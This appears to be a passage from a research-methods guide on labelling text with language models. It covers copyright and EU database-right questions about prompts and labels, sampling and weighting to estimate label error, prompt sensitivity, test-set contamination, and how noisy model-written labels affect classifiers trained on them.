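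Ross wants the full Third Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling. On 7 October it asked to have until 3 November to file its petition, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It has since argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as reported in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The petition still appears to be pending, and the ruling stands for now. Ross could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

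### Putting someone else's scheme or examples in a prompt

The Third Circuit did not consider prompts, so applying its decision to them requires inference. A team that pastes a published codebook into a prompt has copied it, just as LegalEase copied the headnotes. If the codebook is long and reflects choices about wording and examples, it would easily pass the originality test that the headnotes passed.

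Copyright in a category scheme does not necessarily prevent others from using the categories. In a 1997 dispute over the American Dental Association's code of dental procedures, a federal appeals court held that copyright protected the code, including its numbers and descriptions, because there are many ways to classify what dentists do. But the court also held that the association could not stop dentists from using the code to record treatments on their forms. By the same reasoning, a team may borrow the idea of scoring goals from 0 to 2 for specificity, or label posts with categories that someone else devised, but copying the written definitions may infringe copyright.

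The merger doctrine and thin copyright protection make short definitions easier to reuse. There are few ways to explain that spam means unwanted bulk messages, so a court would probably let anyone write that. The law firm Mintz's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* (2025) suggests that the *Ross* litigation may matter most for such fact-like works with "thin" copyright, which generally prevents only very close copying. Prompts often contain very close copies because people paste in codebooks verbatim.

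Fair use may be harder to argue for a codebook than for the posts. Analysing a post serves a different purpose from its author's. A codebook is written to explain how to assign categories, and it is used for the same purpose in a prompt. Under the reasoning in *Ross*, the absence of the codebook's text from the finished classifier would not help the argument much. The outcome would then depend heavily on the effect on the codebook's market.

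If a university publishes its codebook free for others to use, a researcher who puts it in a prompt takes no sales from the university and probably has its implied permission. A company that sells news articles sorted by industry might instead license its 200-page codebook to paying customers. A rival that used the codebook to train a competing classifier, without paying for a license, would be in much the same position as Ross.

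Annotated examples raise a further problem because each may contain a copyrighted text and the annotator's explanation as well as a label. The Third Circuit ruled on the wording of the headnotes and did not need to decide whether anyone could own a grade such as "great" or the link between a question and its best answer. Copying a few labels from a public dataset is unlikely to infringe copyright, but copying hundreds of written explanations might.

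The simplest solution is usually for a team to read several schemes, choose its own categories, and write its own definitions and examples. That takes a day or two and avoids the kind of shortcut that the court held against Ross. If the team needs the original wording, such as to replicate a study, it should check the licence or ask for permission. Many published datasets have Creative Commons licences, some of which rule out commercial use. The Supreme Court has said that being refused permission does not count against fair use.

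Teams that buy labelled examples should also ask the supplier where the examples came from. LegalEase and its subcontractor did the copying, but Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for it. Infringing copyright can cost more than breaching a provider's contract. If the owner registered the copyright in time, American courts can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, regardless of what the examples cost.

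### Who owns the labels

Copyright in the United States requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named a machine as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, the court did not decide how much would be enough.

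The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output, because a prompt does not give enough control over the expression in the output. People can claim copyright in what they add, including changes to the output and a creative selection or arrangement of it. The person who wrote the category scheme in a prompt may therefore hold copyright in the scheme, but not in the labels the model returns.

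A label such as "abusive" would also be too short for copyright, even if a person had written it. The Copyright Office does not register single words and short phrases. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that copyright can protect an extract of eleven words but not words in isolation. The UK's 1988 copyright act covers some computer-generated works with no human author, but English courts have refused to treat one invented word as a literary work. A team probably could not own copyright in the label on a single post in any country. A provider that gives its customers whatever rights it has in their labels is therefore probably giving them no copyright.

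The justifications that Llama wrote for its FineWeb-Edu scores are long enough to count as literary works, but American copyright would not cover them either, because no person wrote them.

A whole set of labels might get some protection because of the choices people made in assembling it. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that a collection of unprotected facts can qualify if someone selected or arranged them with a little creativity. The telephone directory in that case didn't qualify because it listed every subscriber alphabetically. The set of pages that Llama scored probably wouldn't qualify either, because Hugging Face chose them at random. A researcher who picked 300 difficult posts to illustrate the limits of a category would have a better claim, but only to that selection. Others could still copy individual labels or label the same posts themselves.

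Correcting the model's mistakes does little to strengthen a copyright claim. Someone who changes 50 labels out of 1,000 from "abusive" to "harmless" has replaced some unprotected words with others. A team could argue that its corrections are expert judgements. American courts have accepted this argument for estimated prices of used cars and collectable coins, which rested on professional opinion rather than simple records. But the Third Circuit ruled in 2004 that copyright did not cover a manufacturer's part numbers, because employees produced them by applying fixed rules. The stricter the rules in a category scheme, the more the labels resemble those part numbers, so good labelling practice tends to weaken any claim to own the labels.

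A team that wants to keep its labels to itself should therefore rely on secrecy or on a contract with whoever receives them. Most academic teams want others to reuse their labels, so the lack of copyright suits them. They can remove any doubt about reuse by publishing the labels under a licence that waives any rights that may exist.

### The EU database right

The European Union gives the makers of some databases a further right that does not depend on creativity. Under a 1996 directive, a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from taking a substantial part of them. The United States has no equivalent right.

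The EU's database right probably does not cover most labels written by a language model. In 2004, in a case about lists of runners in British horse races, the EU's Court of Justice held that only investment in obtaining existing data counts towards the right, not investment in creating new data. The racing authority had created the lists by deciding which horses would run, so its spending on them did not count. Labelling also seems to create data, since no post has a score from 0 to 5 until someone applies a scheme to it.

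In 2013, however, the English Court of Appeal held that people who record goals at a football match are obtaining facts, because the goals happen whether or not anyone writes them down. A team might likewise claim that its model only records what is already true of each text. This is plausible for a category such as the language of a post, but much less so for "educational value" or "abusive", where the answer depends on how the team defines the term.

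Even if a court accepted the argument, the investment would have to be substantial, and a language model's labels are cheap. Money spent on checking the labels might count towards it, but the Court of Justice has excluded checks that form part of creating the data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, removes the database right from data generated by internet-connected devices. It does not mention labels generated by language models, so the question remains open.

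A European company that spent heavily on gathering several million reviews may hold a database right in the collection, even if it owns neither the reviews nor the labels. Someone who downloads most of that collection to train a classifier would need permission or one of the text and data mining exceptions, which apply to this right as well as to copyright. Only makers based in the EU can claim the right, so an American team that publishes a labelled dataset cannot use the right to stop anyone from copying the labels.

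## Measuring the labels against a human-labelled sample

Once a team knows it may use the labels, it has to compare some of them with human reference labels to find out how many are wrong. The texts should be a random sample from the collection the team wants to classify, because a convenient batch, such as posts that users have already reported, will have a different mix of easy and hard cases.

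At least two people should label each post independently, using the same category scheme as the model and without seeing its labels. Someone who sees "abusive" next to a borderline post may accept that label. Fang and colleagues mention a faster option, in which a strong language model drafts the reference labels and people then check them, but this probably makes agreement look better than it is. Agreement may also look better if one of the human labellers wrote the model's prompt. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a study in which two people and a language model coded the same 200 written answers. Neither person saw the model's labels, yet the model agreed more closely with the one who had turned the codebook into a prompt.

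### An example with 10,000 posts

Suppose the forum's labelling model has labelled 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive.

| | Abusive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 720 | 1,520 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,280 | 8,480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is 90.8%, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 8%. Precision is only 52.6%, so nearly half of the posts that a classifier would receive as examples of abuse are harmless.

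The forum doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them. If a share p comes from n randomly chosen posts, its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 250 posts, the margin on accuracy is plus or minus 3.6 percentage points. The margin on recall is 16 points, because recall depends only on the abusive posts and the sample will hold about 25 of them. The forum could not tell a model that finds two thirds of the abuse from one that finds nearly all of it. Precision is just as uncertain, because the sample will hold only about 38 flagged posts.

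Choosing the sample size for accuracy alone is therefore a mistake when a category is rare. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends a margin of error of one percentage point on accuracy, which takes about 1,475 texts if the model is 96% accurate and the collection is very large. On the forum, a sample of that size would still leave a margin of error of more than 6 points on recall.

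### Labelling more of the suspected positives

Abusive posts are easier to find among the flagged ones, so the forum could label 125 flagged posts and 125 unflagged ones. It could expect about 66 abusive posts in the first group and 3 in the second. Calculated directly from these counts, recall is 66/69, or 96%, and accuracy is 75%. Both figures are badly wrong, because the sample includes one in 12 of the flagged posts but only one in 68 of the unflagged ones.

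The remedy is to weight each post by the size of its group divided by the number of posts sampled from that group. This weight is the inverse of the post's chance of selection, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) calls its inclusion probability. The 66 abusive posts the model caught then represent about 803, and the 3 it missed represent about 204, which brings recall back to 80%.

Splitting the sample this way narrows the margin on precision from 16 points to 9. The margin on recall grows to about 18 points, because the estimate now depends on three missed posts that each represent 68 posts. Even the best split for recall, with about 30 flagged posts and 220 unflagged ones, only reduces its margin to 15 points.

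To measure recall well, the forum has to look for likely misses among the unflagged posts, for example by searching for common insults. If the search found 1,500 posts containing 180 of the 200 misses, the forum could label 100 of those posts, 75 flagged posts and 75 of the remaining unflagged posts. The margin would fall to roughly 11 points, although a single abusive post in that last group would still move the estimate by about 7 points.

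*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check on an automatic scanner that looks for flaws in tests of AI agents. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per test, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed flaws, and their estimates of recall remained very uncertain.

Documents can also be grouped by something other than the model's answer, such as length. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of hiding race from prosecutors, planned to check 80 of 2,081 short documents but only 20 of 2,798 long ones, which take longer to read. Each long document therefore had a weight of about 140, compared with 26 for a short one.

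Without such weights, a figure from a targeted sample describes only that sample. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that a model agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, and rightly warns that this figure is not the model's accuracy on all the texts in the population.

Every post also needs some chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines a strategy that selects only the texts on which the model is least confident. This leaves out the model's confident mistakes, and no weighting can make up for their omission. Another strategy in the paper favours texts with a high predicted chance of error but also includes 10% drawn uniformly, which avoids the problem.

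### Revising the prompt and the category scheme

As Pangakis and Wolken warned, rewording a prompt too much fits it to the 250 posts used to check it, so its score on them will be too high. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 90.8% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score nearly 3 points too high on average, just by chance.

Fang and colleagues divide the human-labelled texts into three parts. The first 10–20% is for experimenting freely, the next 40–60% is for choosing from a fixed list of prompts, and the remaining 20–30% is for testing the chosen prompt once. With 250 forum posts, the last part would contain only five to eight abusive ones, so a team with a rare category needs a larger final test. With 1,000 random posts, the number Pangakis and Wolken used, the margin of error on recall would be about 8 percentage points.

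Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, show how to decide which written labelling rules to revise. They tabulate true against assigned categories, pick out the largest confusions, and read five to ten texts for each. They then decide whether the model broke a clear rule, the human label was wrong or inconsistent, the written rule was unclear, or the scheme would need a new rule. They revise the rules only when the written rule was unclear.

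They tried this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a scheme that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The model recognised only 42% of the events in the "Other" category and labelled 30% of them assassinations. This was partly because the scheme's definition of "assassination" included cases where a body was found with bullet wounds, without requiring any sign that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li added that requirement and specified when "Other" applies. On 1,045 texts not used in the revision, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The score for riots, whose definition they had not changed, also rose from 0.725 to 0.771.

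They did not rewrite the prompt for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model often missed these attacks, but the human labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of troops destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labelled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters. Rewriting the prompt to match those labels might have raised the score without making the model's labels better.

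### How the prompt changes the answers

Changing a prompt's wording or layout can change the labels, even when the category scheme is clear. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) trace variation in labels to five sources: the definition of the concept, the prompt and its context, the model's preferences, how software extracts the label from the answer, and how researchers combine repeated answers. They repeatedly asked models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. Rephrasing the question without changing its meaning shifted the answers by up to 28 percentage points, and asking for an environmental activist's view instead of the founder's shifted them by 85.

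These figures are weak evidence about the error rate on thousands of posts, because the main tests reused a single pair of business descriptions and had no correct answer. An activist's opinion of a business is also arguably a different thing to measure from its founder's. The tests do show that a role such as "you are a strict moderator" is part of the category's definition and needs to be tested with it.

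Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* They had ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort 200 sentences from film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Reversing the numbering of the grades, so that 1 meant "very positive", changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the answers. Moving the worked examples within the prompt changed between 13.5% and 61.5% of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most sensitive to where the examples were placed, and its accuracy fell by 26 points when they came after the sentence.

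Wang and colleagues found that running the same prompt twice, with settings that allow random variation, changed up to 16% of answers. For four of the ten models, reversing the grades did not have a clearly larger effect than repeating the prompt. Five grades of sentiment also leave many borderline cases. In further tests on smaller models, fewer categories improved accuracy and stability, so a choice between "abusive" and "harmless" should be steadier than a choice among five grades.

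Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer removes less error than combining the same number of independent answers. If ρ is the correlation between repeated answers about the same text, N answers are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models ten times each whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten answers were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. These models were fairly small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and labelling posts is a different task. Still, a model that misreads a post once is likely to misread it again, so repetition can't replace the human sample.

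### New versions and other models

A team should test its prompt again whenever it changes the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. New versions got some judgements wrong that their predecessors had got right, although small updates were sometimes less disruptive. Improvements to a category scheme don't always carry over from one model to another. When Tai and Li revised a scheme for classifying politicians' statements to suit Gemma-4-31B, Gemma's F1 on the target category rose by 0.044, but Llama's macro-F1 fell by 0.035.

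The model version can also change without the team noticing. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the name GPT-4o covered three dated versions and the default could change with each release. Recording the exact version helps only while the provider still offers it. The provider withdrew ten of the fifteen models originally named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) in June and July 2026. A team that needs to repeat its labelling years later should use an open-weight model and keep a copy.

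Replacing a model with another that has the same score can change many of the labels. In the forum example, two models could each make 920 mistakes and disagree on anywhere from 0 to 1,840 posts. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Disagreement would probably be lower on a yes-or-no label, where two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

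The pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which a program reads patients' notes for side effects. The true effect of the drug was 1.0. A program that was 85% accurate and made mistakes at random gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was 93.6% accurate but mostly missed side effects in treated patients gave 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate but mostly missed them in untreated patients gave 1.43.

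They found a milder version of the problem in real data, when eight models rescored essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 using human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate. A team should therefore check its error table separately for each group it plans to compare, such as treated and untreated patients or users of different dialects.

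### Errors in the human labels

Human labels contain mistakes too, so some apparent errors by the model are really errors by people. Researchers usually report how far people agree using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two people and with missing labels. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

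Kappa also depends on how common the categories are. In the forum example, comparing the model's labels with the correct ones gives a pₒ of 0.908, a pₑ of 0.778 and a kappa of 0.58. If half of the posts were abusive and the model had the same recall and false positive rate, kappa would rise to 0.72, even though accuracy would fall to 86%. Comparing kappas from collections with different proportions of abusive posts is therefore misleading.

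High agreement among trained coders may depend on more than the written scheme. The team that created the scheme for politicians' statements reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. According to Tai and Li, outside coders who worked from the published text reached only about 0.43. A language model is in the same position as the outside coders, since it works from the written scheme without the details the original team agreed in meetings.

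Mistakes in the human labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Suppose people mislabel 5% of the forum's posts, independently of the model's mistakes. Measured accuracy falls from 90.8% to 86.7%. Measured precision barely changes, but recall drops from 80% to 57%, because people wrongly mark 450 harmless posts as abusive and the model correctly labels most of them harmless. If people and the model instead make the same mistakes, as they might well do on sarcastic posts, measured accuracy could rise to 95.8%.

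*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate errors caused by an ambiguous task from those specific to a model. The study used four education tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. A label one step from the correct one was a "boundary" error, and a label further away was a "conceptual" error. Two graduate students labelled 40 texts per task under the same instructions as the models. If people made one type of error at rate h and the model made it at rate m, the researchers attributed a share h/(h + m) of the model's errors of that type to the task. By this measure, GPT-5 made fewer model-specific errors than GPT-3.5, while the errors attributed to the task differed by less than 1%. Better prompts also mainly reduced model-specific errors.

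The distinction is useful, but much of this result comes from the formula itself. If people mislabel 10% of texts and a model's error rate falls from 35% to 25%, the part of the error attributed to the task only falls from 7.8% to 7.1%, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model mislabelled the same texts. Reading the disputed texts, as Tai and Li did, is slower but gives better evidence.

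A majority vote among annotators does not solve the problem, because people tend to go wrong on the same difficult posts. In Chew and Williams (2026), *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, two people label a random sample and an expert reviews some of it, more often where the two disagree. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert's label from the two human labels and other information. Each sampled post receives the value

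M = μ + (V/ρ)(A − μ)

where μ is the predicted label, A is the expert's label (1 for abusive, 0 for harmless), V is 1 if the expert reviewed the post and 0 otherwise, and ρ is now the probability of a review. If the prediction is 0.7, the chance of review is one in four and the expert finds the post harmless, M is −2.1. That makes no sense for a single post, but the values are right on average because the reviewed posts also stand for those the expert never saw. A second step of the same kind extends the correction to the whole collection.

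Chew and Williams tested the new method on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had checked for personal attacks. They estimated how attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in, and the target value was −1.42. Treating one person's label or the majority vote as correct gave estimates that were off by about 0.33. The new method's average error was close to zero. Using the expert labels alone also removed the bias, but the new method's typical error was about 15% smaller. In a simulation with very unreliable annotators and few expert reviews, the new method gave almost no improvement.

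The "expert" labels in the Wikipedia test came from the combined judgements of other crowdworkers, and the automatic scores came from a simple word-based classifier, so the test is better evidence about the statistics than about language models. The method also cannot correct an expert who misunderstands the category. But its sampling advice is useful for any team, which is to have people label 10–20% of the texts and an expert review 10–25% of those, including some on which everyone agreed. Labelling 10–20% of a collection of millions would cost far more than most teams could afford, so the margins of error above are a better guide to sample size in that case.

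### Test sets the model has already seen

A model's score can also be too high because its training data included the test texts and their labels, a problem known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A developer may collect the dataset's files from the web, along with blog posts that discuss it, or train the model on sets of instructions that contain similar questions. Most of the contaminated test items that *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found in web text included both the question and the correct answer, so a model could remember the answer.

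This evidence comes from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but published labelling datasets face the same risk. The film-review sentences that Wang and colleagues used date from 2013 and the Wikipedia comments from 2017, so recent models could easily have been trained on both. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even when access to a dataset is restricted, its contents can reach new models indirectly, including through distillation. It is also hard to check afterwards whether a model was trained on a dataset, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that this is especially difficult when a company does not disclose its training data.

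The forum can largely avoid contamination by testing on recent posts and keeping its human labels private. It should also keep those labels out of the examples in its prompts. A researcher who must use a published dataset can label a few hundred newer texts under the same scheme and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A drop on the newer texts well beyond the margin of error would suggest that the model was trained on the old labels, although the newer texts may just be harder.

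## What wrong labels do to the trained classifier

Once the forum has estimated its labelling model's recall and false positive rate, it can work out what a classifier would learn from the labels. In the 10,000-post example, the labelling model flagged 80% of the abusive posts and 8% of the harmless ones. The calculation is simplest for category-dependent noise.

### Errors that depend only on the category

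Some posts are ambiguous, so let p be the true probability that a post with a given text is abusive. The probability that the labelling model flags such a post is

q = 0.80p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.72p

With enough training data, the classifier learns to predict q instead of p. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it flags a post only when q is above 0.5, which means p is above 0.42/0.72, or 0.583. It therefore does not flag posts whose true probability of abuse is between 0.5 and 0.583, although they are more likely to be abusive than not. The ranking of posts does not change, because q rises whenever p does. If the forum knows the two error rates, it can restore the best decision by lowering the cut-off to 0.44, the value of q when p is 0.5.

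For a labelling model with recall r and false positive rate f, the cut-off of 0.5 falls at a true probability of

p = (0.5 − f)/(r − f)

This cut-off is above 0.5 when r and f add up to less than 1, as they do here, and below 0.5 when they add up to more. With uniform noise, recall is 1 − ε and the false positive rate is ε. They add up to 1, so the cut-off stays at 0.5 and the best decision is unchanged as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With more than two categories, a larger share of the labels can be wrong without changing the best decision. For example, with ten categories, if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other nine, the correct label stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong.

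This result holds only for a cut-off of 0.5. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a forum that wanted to review every post with at least a 30% chance of being abusive would have to set its cut-off at 34%. The result also assumes plenty of data. Noise brings the scores of abusive and harmless posts closer together, from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0.72 in the forum's case, so the classifier needs roughly 1/0.72² times as many examples, or nearly twice the number, to tell them apart. With too few examples, a neural network may also memorise individual wrong labels. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to reduce this risk in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*.

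With enough data, a classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Suppose every post is either clearly abusive or clearly harmless. The classifier gives the abusive posts a score of about 0.80 and the harmless ones about 0.08, so it sorts all of them correctly, even though 9.2% of its training labels were wrong.

### Errors that depend on the text

The outcome is worse when the labelling model's mistakes follow a pattern in the texts. Suppose that 600 of the forum's 9,000 harmless posts quote abuse to complain about it. The labelling model flags 480 of these, or 80%. Its other 240 false flags are scattered among the remaining 8,400 harmless posts. As before, there are 720 false flags and the false positive rate is 8%.

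If the classifier can recognise posts that quote abuse, it learns to give them a score of 0.80 and flags all 600. It gives the other harmless posts a score of about 0.03 and flags none of them. Its precision is 1,000/1,600, or 62.5%, assuming that the labelling model's misses were scattered and the classifier catches all the abuse. That is better than the labels' 52.6%, but labelling ten million posts instead of 10,000 would not improve it, because the extra labels would repeat the same error on quoted abuse.

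If the labelling model had flagged only 40% of the quoting posts, the classifier would have learned to score them 0.40 and flagged none. The classifier therefore tends to get every text of a recognisable kind right if the labelling model mislabelled fewer than half of them, and every one wrong if it mislabelled more than half. The forum needs to know the labelling model's error rate on each kind of post, which can't be worked out from the overall rate.

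Language models' mistakes seem to follow patterns. Ye and colleagues had Llama-3-70B label a dataset of relationships between words, and about half of its labels were wrong. They compared these labels with correct ones they had artificially corrupted at a similar rate. Under uniform artificial noise, every category had about the same share of errors. Llama's accuracy varied much more between categories, and its wrong labels reflected how the categories were related. Two other language models made similar confusions. These patterns rule out uniform noise, but a table of confusions between categories cannot show whether the errors also depended on the text.

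*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It estimates how a political news article's sentiment towards a topic affects the ideology that people and language models assign to the article. For articles about Donald Trump, the estimated effect was 0.106 with labels from Llama-3.3-70B and 0.043 with human labels, so Llama's labels depended more on sentiment than people's did. A classifier trained on Llama's labels would probably learn the same dependence, because sentiment is easy to detect.

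### Error that more data cannot remove

Lu and Smith express this difference with a formula. Let P be the true probabilities of the categories for a given text, P_S the probabilities with which the labelling model assigns them, and P̂ the probabilities that the classifier learns. The formula measures the distance between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when they are identical. The classifier's expected error is then

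E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

The first term on the right is the gap between the true labels and the model-written ones, and it stays the same however many texts the model labels. The second is the estimation error from training on a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Performance should therefore level off once the second term is small, at a lower level than with correct labels.

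The formula explains well why more labels eventually stop helping, but it doesn't predict how many decisions will be wrong. With the forum's category-dependent errors, the classifier learns a probability of 0.728 for a post whose true probability is 0.9. This adds 0.09 to the first term (using natural logarithms), but the classifier flags the post at either probability.

The formula is also approximate. Neither of its terms can be negative, so it leaves out cases where estimation error improves the classifier. For example, a classifier too simple to recognise quoted abuse as a kind of post might treat it like other complaints, and so fail to learn the labelling model's mistake.

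### GPT-4's labels on 14 social science tasks

Pangakis and Wolken took classification tasks from five published studies and compared BERT classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels with ones trained on the studies' human labels. The tasks included finding hate speech, criticism of scientific papers in tweets, and references to religion or gender in news headlines. They turned every task into a series of yes-or-no decisions. The table gives the median of each measure over the 14 tasks, so the F1 scores cannot be calculated exactly from the precision and recall beside them.

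| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 itself | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels had nearly as high an F1 score as one trained on the same number of human labels, and a far higher score than one trained on a quarter as many. But the first two made different mistakes. The one trained on human labels missed nearly half of the relevant texts, while about half of the texts flagged by the one trained on GPT-4's labels did not belong in the category. Pangakis and Wolken conclude that model-written labels suit tasks where recall matters more than precision. A forum might accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses if a moderator reviews the flagged posts, but it should not if it deletes them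 automatically.

The BERT classifier's low precision also suggests that many of GPT-4's false flags followed patterns that the classifier could learn, which fits GPT-4's tendency to flag loosely related language. If the false flags had been random, the classifier should have dropped many of them and ended up more precise than GPT-4, but it was no more precise.

The cut-off may still explain part of the difference. When Pangakis and Wolken pooled the tasks and tried every possible cut-off, the classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels were only slightly worse overall. Raising the cut-off could therefore improve precision somewhat while lowering recall, but it would not remove false positives that the classifier has learned to score highly.

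Some tasks had losses much larger than the median gap of 0.04. On headlines and posts that mention political groups, BERT's F1 fell from 0.62 with human labels to 0.34 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's own precision on that task was 0.30, and the classifier's was 0.21. F1 fell by about 0.20 on criticism of scientific papers and on hate speech. But GPT-4's labels produced a better classifier for references to race, with an F1 of 0.64 against 0.56. The average loss over the 14 tasks was 0.06.

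The effect of GPT-4's labels also depended on the classifier. RoBERTa, a model of similar size to BERT, had a median F1 of 0.55 with human labels and 0.42 with GPT-4's. When trained on GPT-4's labels to find sentences about the past, it flagged none, although BERT scored 0.79 on the same task. RoBERTa sometimes failed in the same way with human labels, so wrong labels were not the only cause. Mistral-7B, a much larger model, lost a median of 0.12 F1 when trained on GPT-4's labels, while XLNet, which is about BERT's size, did slightly better with them than with human labels.

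#### Dropping inconsistent labels

Pangakis and Wolken also tested whether removing doubtful labels would help. They had GPT-4 label every text three times, with settings that allow random variation. It gave the same answer all three times for about 85% of the texts, and those labels were considerably more accurate than the rest. They then trained BERT on 1,250 texts per task, and again on only the roughly 1,000 with consistent labels. Removing the inconsistent ones lowered F1 by an average of 0.004.

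They take this as evidence that the classifiers are fairly robust to noise. That holds for the kind of noise they removed, but a consistency check cannot find mistakes that the model repeats. They report that accuracy was 19.4% higher for consistent labels. If GPT-4's overall accuracy was 88%, its median in the main experiment, roughly two thirds of its mistakes were among the labels it gave three times in a row, and these stayed in both training sets. The filtered set was also about a fifth smaller, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit of filtering.

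### Labels from small models on four datasets

Lu and Smith are much more pessimistic. They trained RoBERTa on up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets, using labels from either humans or Qwen2.5 (3 or 7 billion parameters), and repeated each training run five times. The classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative; online shop products into four departments; party manifesto sentences into past, present and future; and tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither.

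| | Accuracy: human labels | Accuracy: 3B labels | Accuracy: 7B labels | Agreement between runs: human labels | Agreement between runs: 3B labels | Agreement between runs: 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Products | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

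Training on the model-written labels barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy on film reviews. On products, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points with the smaller model's labels, but by much less with the larger model's.

On manifestos and tweets, accuracy understates the damage because the errors were concentrated in the rarer categories. Macro-F1 on manifestos fell from 79% with human labels to 61% with the 7-billion-parameter model's labels and 42% with the smaller model's. On tweets it fell from 75% to 57% with the larger model's labels, but only to 65% with the smaller model's. A classifier sees few examples of a rare category, so losing some of them to a common one does more harm than the same number of errors elsewhere.

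Lu and Smith's learning curves also level off earlier with model-written labels than with human ones. The formula predicts this if the labels contain systematic errors. But the curves stop at 5,000 texts, a limit the researchers chose to reduce energy use, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with the tens of thousands of labels a team can now buy cheaply.

#### Different answers from each training run

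The last three columns of the table give Krippendorff's alpha, which measures here how much five classifiers agree when trained on the same kind of labels. For manifestos, it fell from 0.84 with human labels to 0.44 with the larger model's labels. All five classifiers gave the same category to 82% of the test sentences when trained on human labels, but to only 30% when trained on the larger model's labels. Two researchers who each trained such a classifier might reach different conclusions about the same party.

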